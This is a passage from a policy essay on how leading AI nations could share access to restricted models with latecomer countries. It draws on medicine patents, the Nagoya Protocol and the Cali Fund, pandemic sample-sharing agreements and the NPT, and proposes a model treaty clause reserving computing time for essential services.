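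In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The proposal's aims included helping developing countries, but it didn't guarantee members a fixed amount of computing power or money. The organization's value to a latecomer would depend on such guarantees and on whether members could outvote China.

A country doesn't have to choose between American and Chinese models. A Kenyan ministry could use an American model every day and keep a Chinese one ready on local machines, if its American contract allowed this.

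### Whether access is enough

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make the best case that good services could satisfy a claim to share in AI, because they separate the entitlement to material benefits from any right to a say in governing the technology. If a foreign model reliably improved a clinic's diagnoses, the patients would benefit whoever owned the model.

Their standard is also demanding, because it requires an actual benefit as well as the opportunity to get one. Offering a free API to a village without electricity would not meet it. They suggest several ways to deliver the benefit, including published research, released models and free services. They give the example of the modern seat belt, which Volvo let all other carmakers use for free after 1959. Releasing a model's weights is similarly generous, but unlike a seat belt, a model can be used to attack a bank.

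The argument from human rights gives less support to richer latecomers. On that argument alone, Chad would have a stronger claim to help for its clinics than Malaysia would for its data centres. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the argument weakens as people's basic needs are met, and that AI may not yet be necessary to meet most of those needs. They therefore add arguments from luck, shared knowledge and global economic justice.

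Critics of dependence think material benefits are not enough. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) calls for Africa to move beyond "passive adoption of foreign models" and for an end to arbitrary, unilateral restrictions on advanced AI. The June order is a good example of the kind of restriction the report opposes. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure recipients into policies they would otherwise reject.

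The 1986 Declaration supports these critics because it covers contributing to development as well as enjoying it. An app gives people something to enjoy, while an API or a set of weights also lets local engineers contribute, without their country having to build a leading model.

Ownership doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, Jani (2026) draws on research in Kenya to argue that pursuing digital sovereignty can deepen dependence. A national data centre could do this if it relied on foreign chips, software and repair contracts. A columnist for Semafor argues that governments control infrastructure by planning it, and can let private companies build it.

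It is more useful to ask how much it would cost to leave a supplier. Suppose a ministry pays $2 million a year for a foreign service. Moving to an open-weight model would cost $3 million once and $2.5 million a year to run. Over five years, the average cost of leaving is:

($3 million + 5 × $2.5 million) ÷ 5 = $3.1 million a year

The supplier could raise its price by more than half before moving would save the ministry money. If the ministry had already tested the alternative and trained its staff, so that moving cost only $0.5 million, the limit would fall to $2.6 million. Preparation also protects against a sudden cutoff, when the ministry would have no time to negotiate. The June order left Anthropic's other models running, so most customers had a substitute, but a broader order might not leave them one.

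Access to services can therefore satisfy much of a claim to development if the recipient can leave without serious loss and the supplier cannot stop the service at will. The treaty's access terms have to prevent such a cutoff. They matter even more when a model is too dangerous to release, because the recipient cannot keep a copy.

### Matching the offer to the country

Leaders should first provide the resource whose shortage most limits a latecomer country's use of AI. They should provide it in the form that is hardest to take back, as long as that form doesn't add serious danger. That means publishing the weights of a translation model, but offering only supervised access, with a guarantee of continued service, to a model that can hack into banks.

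| Latecomer | What limits it most | What to offer first |
|---|---|---|
| Least-developed country, such as Chad | Electricity, connections and skills | Money for infrastructure, training, and small open-weight models that work offline |
| Host of foreign data centres, such as Malaysia | Licences, and few companies of its own | Chips for local operators on the same security terms as American ones, and help for chip designers |
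| Large country with AI companies, such as India | Advanced chips and keeping its researchers | Computing power for training, open weights and research jobs at home |
| Rich latecomer, such as the United Arab Emirates | Permission to buy chips | Licences tied to inspections, with no need for money |

Every group also needs protection for its banks, hospitals and power grids, so access to defensive tools such as Mythos should depend on how important and secure those systems are, rather than on a country's wealth or alliances.

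A latecomer's government will sometimes disagree with an AI leader about what limits the country most. Malaysia might prefer cash to chips, or Chad might want a data centre that an outside expert considers premature. When the payment is compensation, the recipient should normally be able to choose among options of equal value, as long as the public benefits. The parties should value each option at what the recipient would have paid for it. Otherwise a cloud company could claim to have given $10 million by donating computing time that the country lacked the engineers to use.

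## Writing access terms: medicines, genetic resources and pathogens

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, and the American government later decided who could keep using it. A treaty could settle such decisions in advance, and governments already have three kinds of access clause to copy. For medicines, a government can let other manufacturers make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent. For genetic resources, a country gives companies access in return for a share of what they earn. For influenza, vaccine makers sign supply contracts years before anyone needs the vaccine.

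### Overriding a patent

TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to grant patents on medicines. Article 31 lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which authorises someone else to make a patented product without the owner's consent. *A one-time-only combination* (Weber and Mills, 2010) lists the conditions: the producer normally has to ask the owner first, the owner must receive adequate payment, and the product must go mainly to the domestic market.

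In 2001 WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration, which confirmed that each government may choose its own grounds for a compulsory licence and decide what counts as an emergency. In an emergency, the producer doesn't have to ask the patent owner for a licence first. Rich countries found this hard to oppose because they had just considered overriding patents themselves. A month before the Doha meeting, Canada had threatened to override Bayer's patent on an anthrax drug, according to *Canada and access to medicines in developing countries*.

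But a country without a drug factory cannot use permission to make pills, and the domestic-market condition limited what a foreign factory could make for it. In 2003 members agreed on a solution. The importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much, and the exporting country licenses a manufacturer to fill that order. The manufacturer marks the pills so that nobody can pass them off as the original. ASIL's *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda* explains that members decided in December 2005 to make the arrangement permanent as Article 31bis. Two-thirds of them had to accept the change, which took until 2017.

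### Rwanda's order

Rwanda was the first country to import medicines this way. Canada gave the dates in a 2010 statement to the WTO, which appears in Knowledge Ecology International's *Canada’s Intervention to TRIPS Council*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | The Canadian company Apotex submits a three-in-one HIV pill to Canada's drug regulator |
| June 2006 | The regulator finishes its review, but no country has asked for the pill |
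| 13 July 2007 | Apotex asks three patent owners for permission |
| 19 July 2007 | Rwanda tells the WTO that it wants 15.6 million tablets |
| 19 September 2007 | Canada grants the licence |
| May 2008 | Apotex announces that it has won Rwanda's public tender |
| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6.8 million tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships another 7.6 million |

At two tablets a day, the order was enough for:

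15.6 million ÷ (2 × 365) ≈ 21,000 people for one year

This matches the figure of 21,000 patients in Esmail and Kohler (2012), *The politics behind the implementation of the WTO Paragraph 6 Decision*. About 33 million people were living with HIV at the time.

Canada argued that its system had worked, since the licensing took just over two months out of three and a half years. Apotex spent the rest developing the drug, waiting for a customer, competing for the tender and making the pills. This account of the delays is fair, but a company has to repeat the licensing for every order. According to IP-Watch (2009), Apotex said it would not use the route again because each licence required a long procedure and covered only one drug and one country. *Canada's implementation of the Paragraph 6 Decision* lists further defects in Canada's own law, including a restricted choice of medicines and a bar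 on re-exporting them, which kept countries from buying in bulk.

Weber and Mills think fear of retaliation was the bigger obstacle. After Thailand licensed an HIV drug made by Abbott, the company refused to launch several new medicines there, and the United States put Thailand on a trade watch list. Under the 2003 arrangement an importing country also has to announce its plans, which gives companies and governments time to press it to back down.

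Meanwhile, HIV drugs became much cheaper by another route. A year's treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 when combination therapies first came out. The Indian company Cipla offered it for about $350 in 2001, and by 2010 the older drugs cost 99% less than they had in 2000. India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so Cipla needed no licence to copy the drugs. By the time Rwanda placed its order, it could buy older HIV drugs from several Indian companies.

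The threat of a compulsory licence can be enough to lower prices, because the patent owner may offer a discount to avoid one. Brazil won discounts on HIV drugs this way, but it had factories that could have made the drugs under a licence, which Rwanda lacked.

### The COVID-19 decision

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked WTO members to suspend patents, trade secrets and some other rights over all COVID-19 products. In June 2022 members agreed only to let developing countries, for five years, authorise production of COVID-19 vaccines without first asking the patent owner, and export any share of them to other developing countries. This removed the most awkward conditions of Article 31 for these vaccines. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to add tests and treatments, but never agreed.

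Nobody appears to have made a vaccine under the decision, which came too late. By mid-2022 the world had more doses than it could use, and the South African manufacturer Aspen, which already had a voluntary licence for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, was struggling to find buyers.

The decision also did not give anyone access to trade secrets. Moderna had promised in 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, so the South African company Afrigen was free to copy its vaccine. But without Moderna's help, Afrigen needed months to produce a small laboratory batch.

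### A licence to copy a model

Copying a closed AI model would be harder still. A drug patent has to disclose the invention, and a competent chemist can work from that. The developer of a closed model publishes neither its weights nor the full method of training it, so a treaty giving Kenya the right to copy Claude would not enable Kenya to do so. Even with the weights, Kenya would need chips to run them, and a licence for Nvidia's patents would not help a country that has no advanced chip factory.

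An exception to export controls would be more useful, because countries would get the goods themselves. A government could notify an international office that its hospitals needed 500 chips, and the supplier could ship them without waiting for a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders would have worked similarly. To avoid Apotex's problem, one notification should cover many buyers in several countries, so that a supplier has enough business to justify the paperwork.

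Most of the fall in HIV drug prices came from suppliers that patents did not yet bind, which suggests that access depends on more than the wording of an access clause. Open-weight models now play a similar role in AI. A treaty that banned their release but added a complicated exception for poor countries could easily leave those countries worse off.

### Consent and agreed terms

The Nagoya Protocol, which governments adopted in 2010, covers access to genetic resources such as plants and microbes. A company that wants a plant from Kenya, for example, must first get Kenya's consent if Kenyan law requires it. The two sides then agree on terms, which might include royalties, research jobs or a share in any patent. The country where the company does its research has to check that it got Kenya's consent.

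This gives the provider a real right to refuse. But the two sides, often a small ministry and a large company's lawyers, must negotiate each deal separately, before either knows whether the plant is worth anything. The United States has not joined the protocol, and in many cases companies can avoid it by downloading a plant's genetic sequence from a public database instead of collecting the plant.

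Governments created the Cali Fund to deal with those downloads. It began operating in February 2025 and asks companies in industries such as medicines, cosmetics and plant breeding to pay 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue if they use sequence data. The two rates give the same sum when profit is 10% of revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion and a profit of $2 billion, they differ:

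1% × $2 billion = $20 million

0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million

The fund's designers mentioned that it might raise $1 billion a year. By October 2026 it had received $7,085 from three small companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The first, a British firm called TierraViva AI, paid $1,000. The fund earned $7 in interest on this in 2025 and paid $10 in fees, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026).

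Payment is voluntary, so a company that pays puts itself at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. Companies also fear paying twice, because a country might ignore the fund's certificate and demand its own fee. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation says the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data to discover medicines. The complaint about data use has some merit, since a researcher may compare thousands of sequences without any single one leading to a product.

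At October's biodiversity conference in Armenia, the president's draft decision kept the same rates and proposed a working group to develop the scheme further. If the fund reaches $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected, the draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would also let it distribute money before governments settle the final formula.

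Prior consent could work for data that nobody has put online yet. Ghana might let a developer use its hospital scans in return for the weights of the resulting medical model. Once the scans are public, Ghana loses that leverage, as it would with a genetic sequence. Developers have already collected most of the text on the web, so a latecomer that wants payment for it needs a levy. The Cali Fund is a reason to doubt that voluntary levies will work, including the contributions that Guterres hopes technology platforms will make to a Global Fund for AI.

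### The influenza contracts

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). Indonesia objected that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Other governments complained that withholding the samples put everyone at risk, but they also negotiated, and in 2011 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

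Laboratories around the world send viruses with pandemic potential to a WHO network. A vaccine maker that wants these viruses signs a standard contract and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can promise, for example, to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, to reserve at least 10% at affordable prices, or to license manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also together pay $28 million a year, half of the network's annual running cost when governments negotiated these terms.

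The payments have brought in well over $200 million, far more than the Cali Fund has raised. The companies are few, the WHO knows who they are, and they depend on its network for their work. Nobody has tested the promise of vaccines, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. A government could stop a factory from exporting its donated doses, because the contract binds only the company.

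### The Pandemic Agreement

During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, is meant to keep that from happening again by extending the influenza approach to other pathogens. Article 12 sets up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System (PABS), under which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences and participating manufacturers sign binding contracts with the WHO ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

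In a pandemic emergency, each of these manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. It would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to supply 10 million, including at least 5 million free. The WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

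TWN considers the promise weak because only the donated 10% is guaranteed and the rest depends on the manufacturer's "nature and capacity". Even if the latecomers in the earlier illustration, who make up 68% of the world's population, received the WHO's full 20%, they would get less than a third of what equal shares per person would give them. They would, however, get it while the pandemic was still spreading.

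Article 12 is much firmer than the provisions on technology. Article 11 asks governments to "promote" and "encourage" the transfer of know-how on mutually agreed terms, so a company can decline.

### Why the annex is unfinished

None of this applies yet, because governments have not agreed on the annex that will set out the details of PABS. They missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 gave themselves another year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that the target is now the World Health Assembly in May 2027. A ninth round of talks ended in Geneva on 13 November without agreement, though the Brazilian co-chair said there had been considerable progress on access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that further rounds are due in January, February and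 March.

The hardest dispute is over the contracts. In December 2025, more than 80 countries, mostly from Africa and the cross-regional Group for Equity, submitted complete draft contracts for the annex. These countries want companies to accept their obligations before getting access to a pathogen. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the European Union opposes such contracts and that its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls the approach "transactional". *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes a narrower disagreement. Both sides' proposals include binding contracts, but the EU and other industrialised countries don't want the full obligations to apply to every kind of user from the earliest stage of research. They fear that this would slow research, burden small companies and drive users outside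 the system.

The other main dispute is over who controls the data. Under the African countries' "federated" model, each country or region keeps its samples and raw data, and a manufacturer must sign a contract with the WHO before using them. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules and make them easier to access. The EU's model would probably attract more researchers, but the African model gives those who provide samples and data more certainty of getting something in return.

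Some negotiators argue that manufacturers may get the sequences anyway. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that finding data somewhere is different from lawful access that countries can trace. Traceability would help countries trust the system, but it would not make a company sign if the company could find the same sequence in an open database.

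Zampetti warned in September that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement, according to Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (2026). That month's talks were calmer. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that delegates were moving closer on several points but were still discussing basic matters such as which pathogens to cover and whether to leave influenza to its own framework.

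### Choices for an AI clause

These arrangements differ in ways that matter for AI too.

| Arrangement | How access or payment begins | Amount | When parties commit | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 31bis | A government licenses each order | Whatever the importer requests | Once the need arises | States, and patent owners through them |
| Nagoya Protocol | The two sides negotiate each deal | Whatever they agree | Before the research | States, and users through national law and contracts |
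| Cali Fund | The company decides to pay | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | Never | Nobody |
| Influenza framework | A contract takes effect in a pandemic | At least 10% under the main vaccine options | Beforehand | Companies that sign |
| Pandemic Agreement | The same, once the annex is in force | Target of 20%, at least half of it donated | Beforehand | Companies that sign, and states that join |

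For AI, the timing of an access agreement probably matters most. Rivals may soon match a model like Mythos, so a country that started negotiating only when the model appeared could easily get access after attackers did. Companies would also sign more readily before the next dangerous model exists, when they don't yet know which of them will build it.

A fixed percentage is easier to enforce than a promise of best efforts, but it can be too high for a small company. The EU's worry about early research also applies to AI, since a university that tests a Ghanaian data set should not have to promise a 20 percent share. The full obligation could start when a developer first lets outsiders use the finished model.

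Companies can also sign contracts when their governments refuse to join. The United States has left the WHO, but an American vaccine maker can still sign a WHO contract. An AI developer could likewise sign one with a treaty agency, though its government could forbid it to deliver what it promised.

### What latecomers can offer

Indonesia got the influenza framework because it had a virus that vaccine makers needed. Latecomer nations have several things that AI leaders want, but most are easier to replace than that virus was.

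| Asset | Can leaders find a substitute? | What does withholding cost the latecomer? |
|---|---|---|
| Data, such as recordings of rarely written languages | Usually, except for a product aimed at those speakers | Little, as long as the data are still private |
| Minerals, such as Congolese cobalt | Not quickly, but other mines and materials can replace them in time | Export income |
| Electricity and sites, as in Johor or the Gulf | Yes, at a higher price and with some delay | Investment and taxes |
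| Chip assembly and testing, as in Malaysia | Only over several years | Many jobs, and perhaps the industry |
| Cooperation with inspections | No, if chips are in the country | Little money, but possibly sanctions and a greater shared danger |

Minerals give less leverage over AI developers than they seem to. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and the price more than doubled after it restricted exports in 2025. But most cobalt goes into batteries and alloys, so a shortage would hurt carmakers long before AI developers. The income also matters far more to the Congolese government than buying the cobalt does to Microsoft.

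Latecomers' best bargaining asset is their cooperation with inspections, because the leading AI countries cannot get it elsewhere. American officials cannot search a warehouse in Johor without Malaysia's help, so their export controls on China already depend partly on Malaysian customs officers. A compute cap would depend on similar help from every country with many chips. Countries without nuclear weapons made a similar trade when they accepted inspections in return for promised help with civilian nuclear power.

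Withholding inspections is also the most dangerous threat latecomers can make, as withholding virus samples was for Indonesia. If a hidden laboratory caused a catastrophe, Malaysians would suffer too. Latecomers would be safer settling the exchange of inspections for access to models before the treaty takes effect. Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement requires all parts of its sharing system to start at the same time. An AI treaty could likewise start routine inspections and access to models on the same day.

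Chad has few chips to inspect and little else that AI developers need, so it would probably get poor terms if it negotiated alone. In the pandemic talks, Algeria speaks for 47 African members of the WHO and three other countries. If latecomers bargained over AI in such a group, Malaysia's leverage could win terms that also applied to Chad. Malaysia would have to turn down a better deal for itself, and it might do so only if the group could offer something in return, such as a joint market for Malaysian chip designers.

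### A model clause

The clause below applies to a restricted model, meaning one its developer keeps off general sale because it is dangerous. The 20% figure in it comes from the Pandemic Agreement, but the clause omits the flexibility that TWN criticises.

> Before a company lets outsiders use a restricted model, it must sign a standard contract with the treaty's agency. From the first day of that use, it must reserve 20% of the computing time for organisations that run essential services in latecomer countries. If it limits the number of users for safety, it must also reserve 20% of the places. Half of the reserved time is free, and the rest costs no more than running the model. These organisations get the same version as other customers, on the same day, and must pass the same security checks. The agency chooses the organisations in advance, based on the share of a country's people who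 depend on each service. The company may suspend a user only for misuse or a security failure, and independent reviewers must confirm or reverse the suspension within 14 days. No government may order a suspension because of a user's nationality. Members will bar a company that breaks these terms from selling any AI service in their countries.

Under this clause, 40 of the first 200 organisations to use a model like Mythos would have been in latecomer countries. A payment company in India or Rwanda could have qualified, because the test is the share of people who depend on a service. The 40 places are part of the 200, so the clause adds no users, and the security checks stay the same.

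The cost would be manageable. Suppose outside use of the model is worth $2 billion a year at list prices. The reserved time is then worth $400 million. A hundred passes over a large bank's code cost $120,000 in the earlier example, so the reserve would cover:

$400 million ÷ $120,000 ≈ 3,300 organisations

Companies, governments and recipients could all try to get round the clause:

| Evasion | Possible remedy |
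|---|---|
| The company keeps the model to itself but sells security reports written with it | Count any service that relies on the model as outside use |
| A subsidiary that has not signed offers the model | Bind every company under the same ownership |
| The company calls early customers "testers" | Count all use by outsiders, paid or unpaid |
| Latecomers get a slower service or one with functions removed | Let the agency run the same tests on both services |
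| Security checks require something only American organisations have | Publish the checks and accept equivalent proof |
| An American bank's branch in Nairobi takes a Kenyan place | Require local ownership or a public-service role |
| Nobody uses the reserved time because the engineers are missing | Make the company pay the value of unused time into a training fund |
| A recipient resells access or uses it to attack others | Name each user, monitor use and suspend offenders |
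| A ministry presents its surveillance unit as an essential service | Let the agency inspect the work and close that account |

The clause would be hardest to enforce against the company's own government. The June order named foreign nationals openly, but the next one could bar "high-risk locations" that are all abroad. Reviewers could compare the barred organisations with similar American ones that kept their access, but by the time they finished, a bank in Nairobi might already have lost the weeks it needed to repair its software. The agency could prepare by arranging for a second developer in another country to take over the service, if one has a good enough model.

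## Winning consent: who decides, what is promised and when limits end

An access clause protects a latecomer only as long as the leading governments respect it. Before signing a treaty, a latecomer needs to know who will make decisions under it, what happens if a leading government breaks a promise, and when the limits will end. The main precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Nearly every country has accepted unequal rights under it in return for promises from the strongest states, and there are now more than fifty years of evidence on how well those promises were kept.

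### The nuclear bargain

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI requires members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It also set an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide how long to extend the treaty.

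India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1965 it had co-sponsored a UN resolution calling for "an acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and it thought the treaty lacked one. Non-nuclear states had to give up the weapons at once, while the five nuclear powers only had to negotiate disarmament. Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, defended his country's 1998 nuclear tests in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. India also had a security motive, since it had lost a war to China in 1962 and China had tested a bomb two years later. But whatever India's motives were, the objection to dividing countries by when they first tested a bomb is sound, because that date shows nothing about how responsibly a country will behave.

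### How the promises turned out

The promise not to acquire weapons has held up best. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American alliances also helped, because they gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb. North Korea is the only member to have used the withdrawal clause. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), North Korea gave notice in 1993, changed its mind before the notice expired, and withdrew in 2003. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

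The record on sharing peaceful nuclear technology is mixed. The IAEA helps poorer members with cancer treatment, crop breeding and nuclear safety, but its target for voluntary contributions to this work was only about €90 million in 2022. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of the most sensitive technology even to NPT members. In 2008 the group allowed civil nuclear sales to India, a powerful country that still refused to join the treaty. This gave India much of the access to civil nuclear technology that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get.

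Disarmament is the weakest part. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Most of the fall came from deals between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended, and the last of those deals has expired. All five nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear bombs, tried to enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament at the International Court of Justice. In 2016 the court dismissed the three cases that had gone ahead, against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, without deciding whether any of them had broken that duty.

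Enforcement is unequal by design. IAEA inspectors can report a non-nuclear state to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states are the only members with a veto, but no inspector checks whether those five are disarming.

The vote on extending the NPT gave non-nuclear members their one strong source of leverage, because they held the majority. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. The accompanying decisions called for a nuclear test ban by 1996 and talks on ending the production of bomb material, and a separate resolution backed a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Governments finished negotiating the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force, and the other two aims remain unmet. Members could have extended the NPT for another fixed period and reviewed progress before renewing it again, but they gave up that leverage in return for political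 commitments that nobody could enforce.

### What non-nuclear states gained

Defenders of the NPT reply that non-nuclear states also joined for their own safety. Argentina is safer if Brazil has no bomb, and Brazil is safer if Argentina has none. The number of pairs of countries that could fight a nuclear war with each other rises quickly as weapons spread:

9 countries: 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs

25 countries: 25 × 24 ÷ 2 = 300 pairs

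Most of these pairs would never fight, but each adds a chance of accident or miscalculation. This is a good reason to prefer the NPT to no treaty, but a weaker defence of its particular terms, since serious disarmament would have made non-nuclear states safer still. The gain was also uneven. If it had joined, India would have had to face a nuclear-armed China without a bomb of its own, while New Zealand gave up almost nothing.

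A compute cap could have the same mix of merits and faults. Malaysia might be much safer under one and still have a fair complaint about how the leaders divided rights and duties.

### An NPT for AI

The most developed version of the idea is the Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge. An international agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and check that countries met them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency hadn't found compliant.

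Belfield argues that the agreement would be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls. Each sensitive nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a few governments need to actively support the agreement. Chips also age quickly, which makes it hard for a country to stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

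The plan improves on the NPT in one important way, because a country's status would depend on its safeguards and could change. Saudi Arabia, for example, could qualify by regulating its developers well. The NPT recognises only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India cannot qualify whatever it does. Belfield still expects critics to call the agreement an unfair divide between haves and have-nots. He replies that export controls already exist and will probably continue, so a published route to compliance is better than none.

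That is true, but it compares the offer with a restriction that the same governments imposed. Belfield also expects countries to have an incentive to join "whether they initially agreed with it or not", since they need the chips. Joining on those terms shows that a country cannot manage without the chips. The penalty would hardly threaten the United States, which is one of the suppliers. If Washington broke the standards, Taiwan would have to withhold chips from the country it relies on for protection.

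An enforceable promise matters most to a party that cannot retaliate if the promise is broken. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine had never fully controlled the weapons, so keeping them might not have deterred Russia, but once it had given them up, it could no longer withhold them when Russia broke its promise.

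A latecomer can work out how reliable a promise has to be. If it gives up $100 million a year in return for access worth $150 million, the leader has to deliver at least this often for the deal to break even:

$100 million ÷ $150 million = 67% of the time

A leader that stops receiving inspections can cut off chips the next day, while a latecomer that stops receiving access may have no comparable response. The treaty should supply one. These terms would correct the NPT's main faults:

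| Fault in the NPT | Term for an AI treaty |
|---|---|
| A past date fixes each country's status | Any country that meets the safety standards gets the same rights |
| Non-nuclear states act at once, while the five only negotiate | Limits on leaders, payments and access begin on the same day as limits on latecomers |
| Inspectors check only one side's main promise | The same inspectors check the leaders' laboratories and whether they are delivering access |
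| The five can veto action against themselves | A leader has no vote on whether it has broken its promises, and loses its exemptions if it has |
| A country outside the treaty got special terms | Members may not give outsiders better access than fellow members receive |

### What counts as agreement

A signature doesn't prove that a state consented freely. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. In 1969, developing countries wanted the convention to cover economic pressure too, but had to settle for a separate declaration condemning it. Anwar accepted an American condition because Malaysia had "no other choice". His acceptance would therefore probably be valid in law, but it is poor evidence that the condition was fair.

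A seat and a vote give a latecomer the most control, if the vote can bind the leading countries. A hundred countries can outvote the United States in the General Assembly, but that can't force it to export any chips. A smaller body with binding powers would be more useful, even if latecomers held only enough votes to block changes that hurt them. They wouldn't have even this blocking power under the council in the 2025 draft, because only the US and China would start with vetoes.

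Consultation is weaker because the leader can listen and then do as it planned. It still helps when officials lack information. If BIS had consulted Brazil before putting the Pecém project on the November list, Brazil could have explained the project and might have avoided the listing. BIS is taking comments until January on a rule that has applied since November, so businesses must bear its cost while they argue against it.

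A right to reasons and an appeal helps most with individual decisions, such as a refused licence or a suspended account. It gives a small country a protection that doesn't depend on its bargaining strength. But a reviewer who can only check whether officials followed the rule cannot help a country that objects to the rule itself.

The weakest claim is that a state would have agreed if asked. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's strict version, a principle fails if anyone affected could reasonably reject it. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". The fact that someone would have agreed to certain terms is at most a reason to think them fair.

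This kind of consent is most plausible in an emergency, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. Suppose a developer discovers that a widely used model can help people design a pandemic virus, and the US orders cloud companies to block it worldwide for 30 days. There would be no time for a conference first. Kenya would probably accept the order if it also applied in the United States, spared hospitals where possible and ended automatically.

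But the surgeon has to ask once the patient wakes up, and a government can respond within hours. After a month, the US would need Kenya's actual agreement or a decision by a body in which Kenya had a say. The order would also fail the test if it barred only foreigners, as the June 2026 order on Mythos did, because a German bank with good security could reasonably reject it.

Latecomers can also object that nobody asked them whether they accept the dangers of AI. Guterres said in July that societies are part of an AI experiment "without a plan, and without consent", according to UN in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. If leading countries need consent to restrict others, they also need it to build systems that could harm people everywhere. This strengthens the case for limits, and for giving latecomers a say over what leading laboratories may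 do.

### Where the talks stand

No government is negotiating anything like an NPT for AI at the UN. The UN's two new AI bodies have little power. One, an independent scientific panel that published a preliminary report in July 2026, assesses evidence but makes no policy recommendations. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share experience.

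The Dialogue reaches countries that other forums leave out. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, according to Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the Dialogue in Geneva. The next session is in New York in May 2027. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

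Most of the discussion was about access. In consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) finds that access to AI was the one recurring theme on which states might make real commitments, and that they said little about where to address AI's risks to peace and security.

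The Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, wants technology transfer, voluntary funding and freedom for its members to set their own policies. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) warns that the next divide will be over "the capacity to shape technology". The South Centre is more specific. It wants developing countries to help set safety standards and evaluation methods, and to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource.

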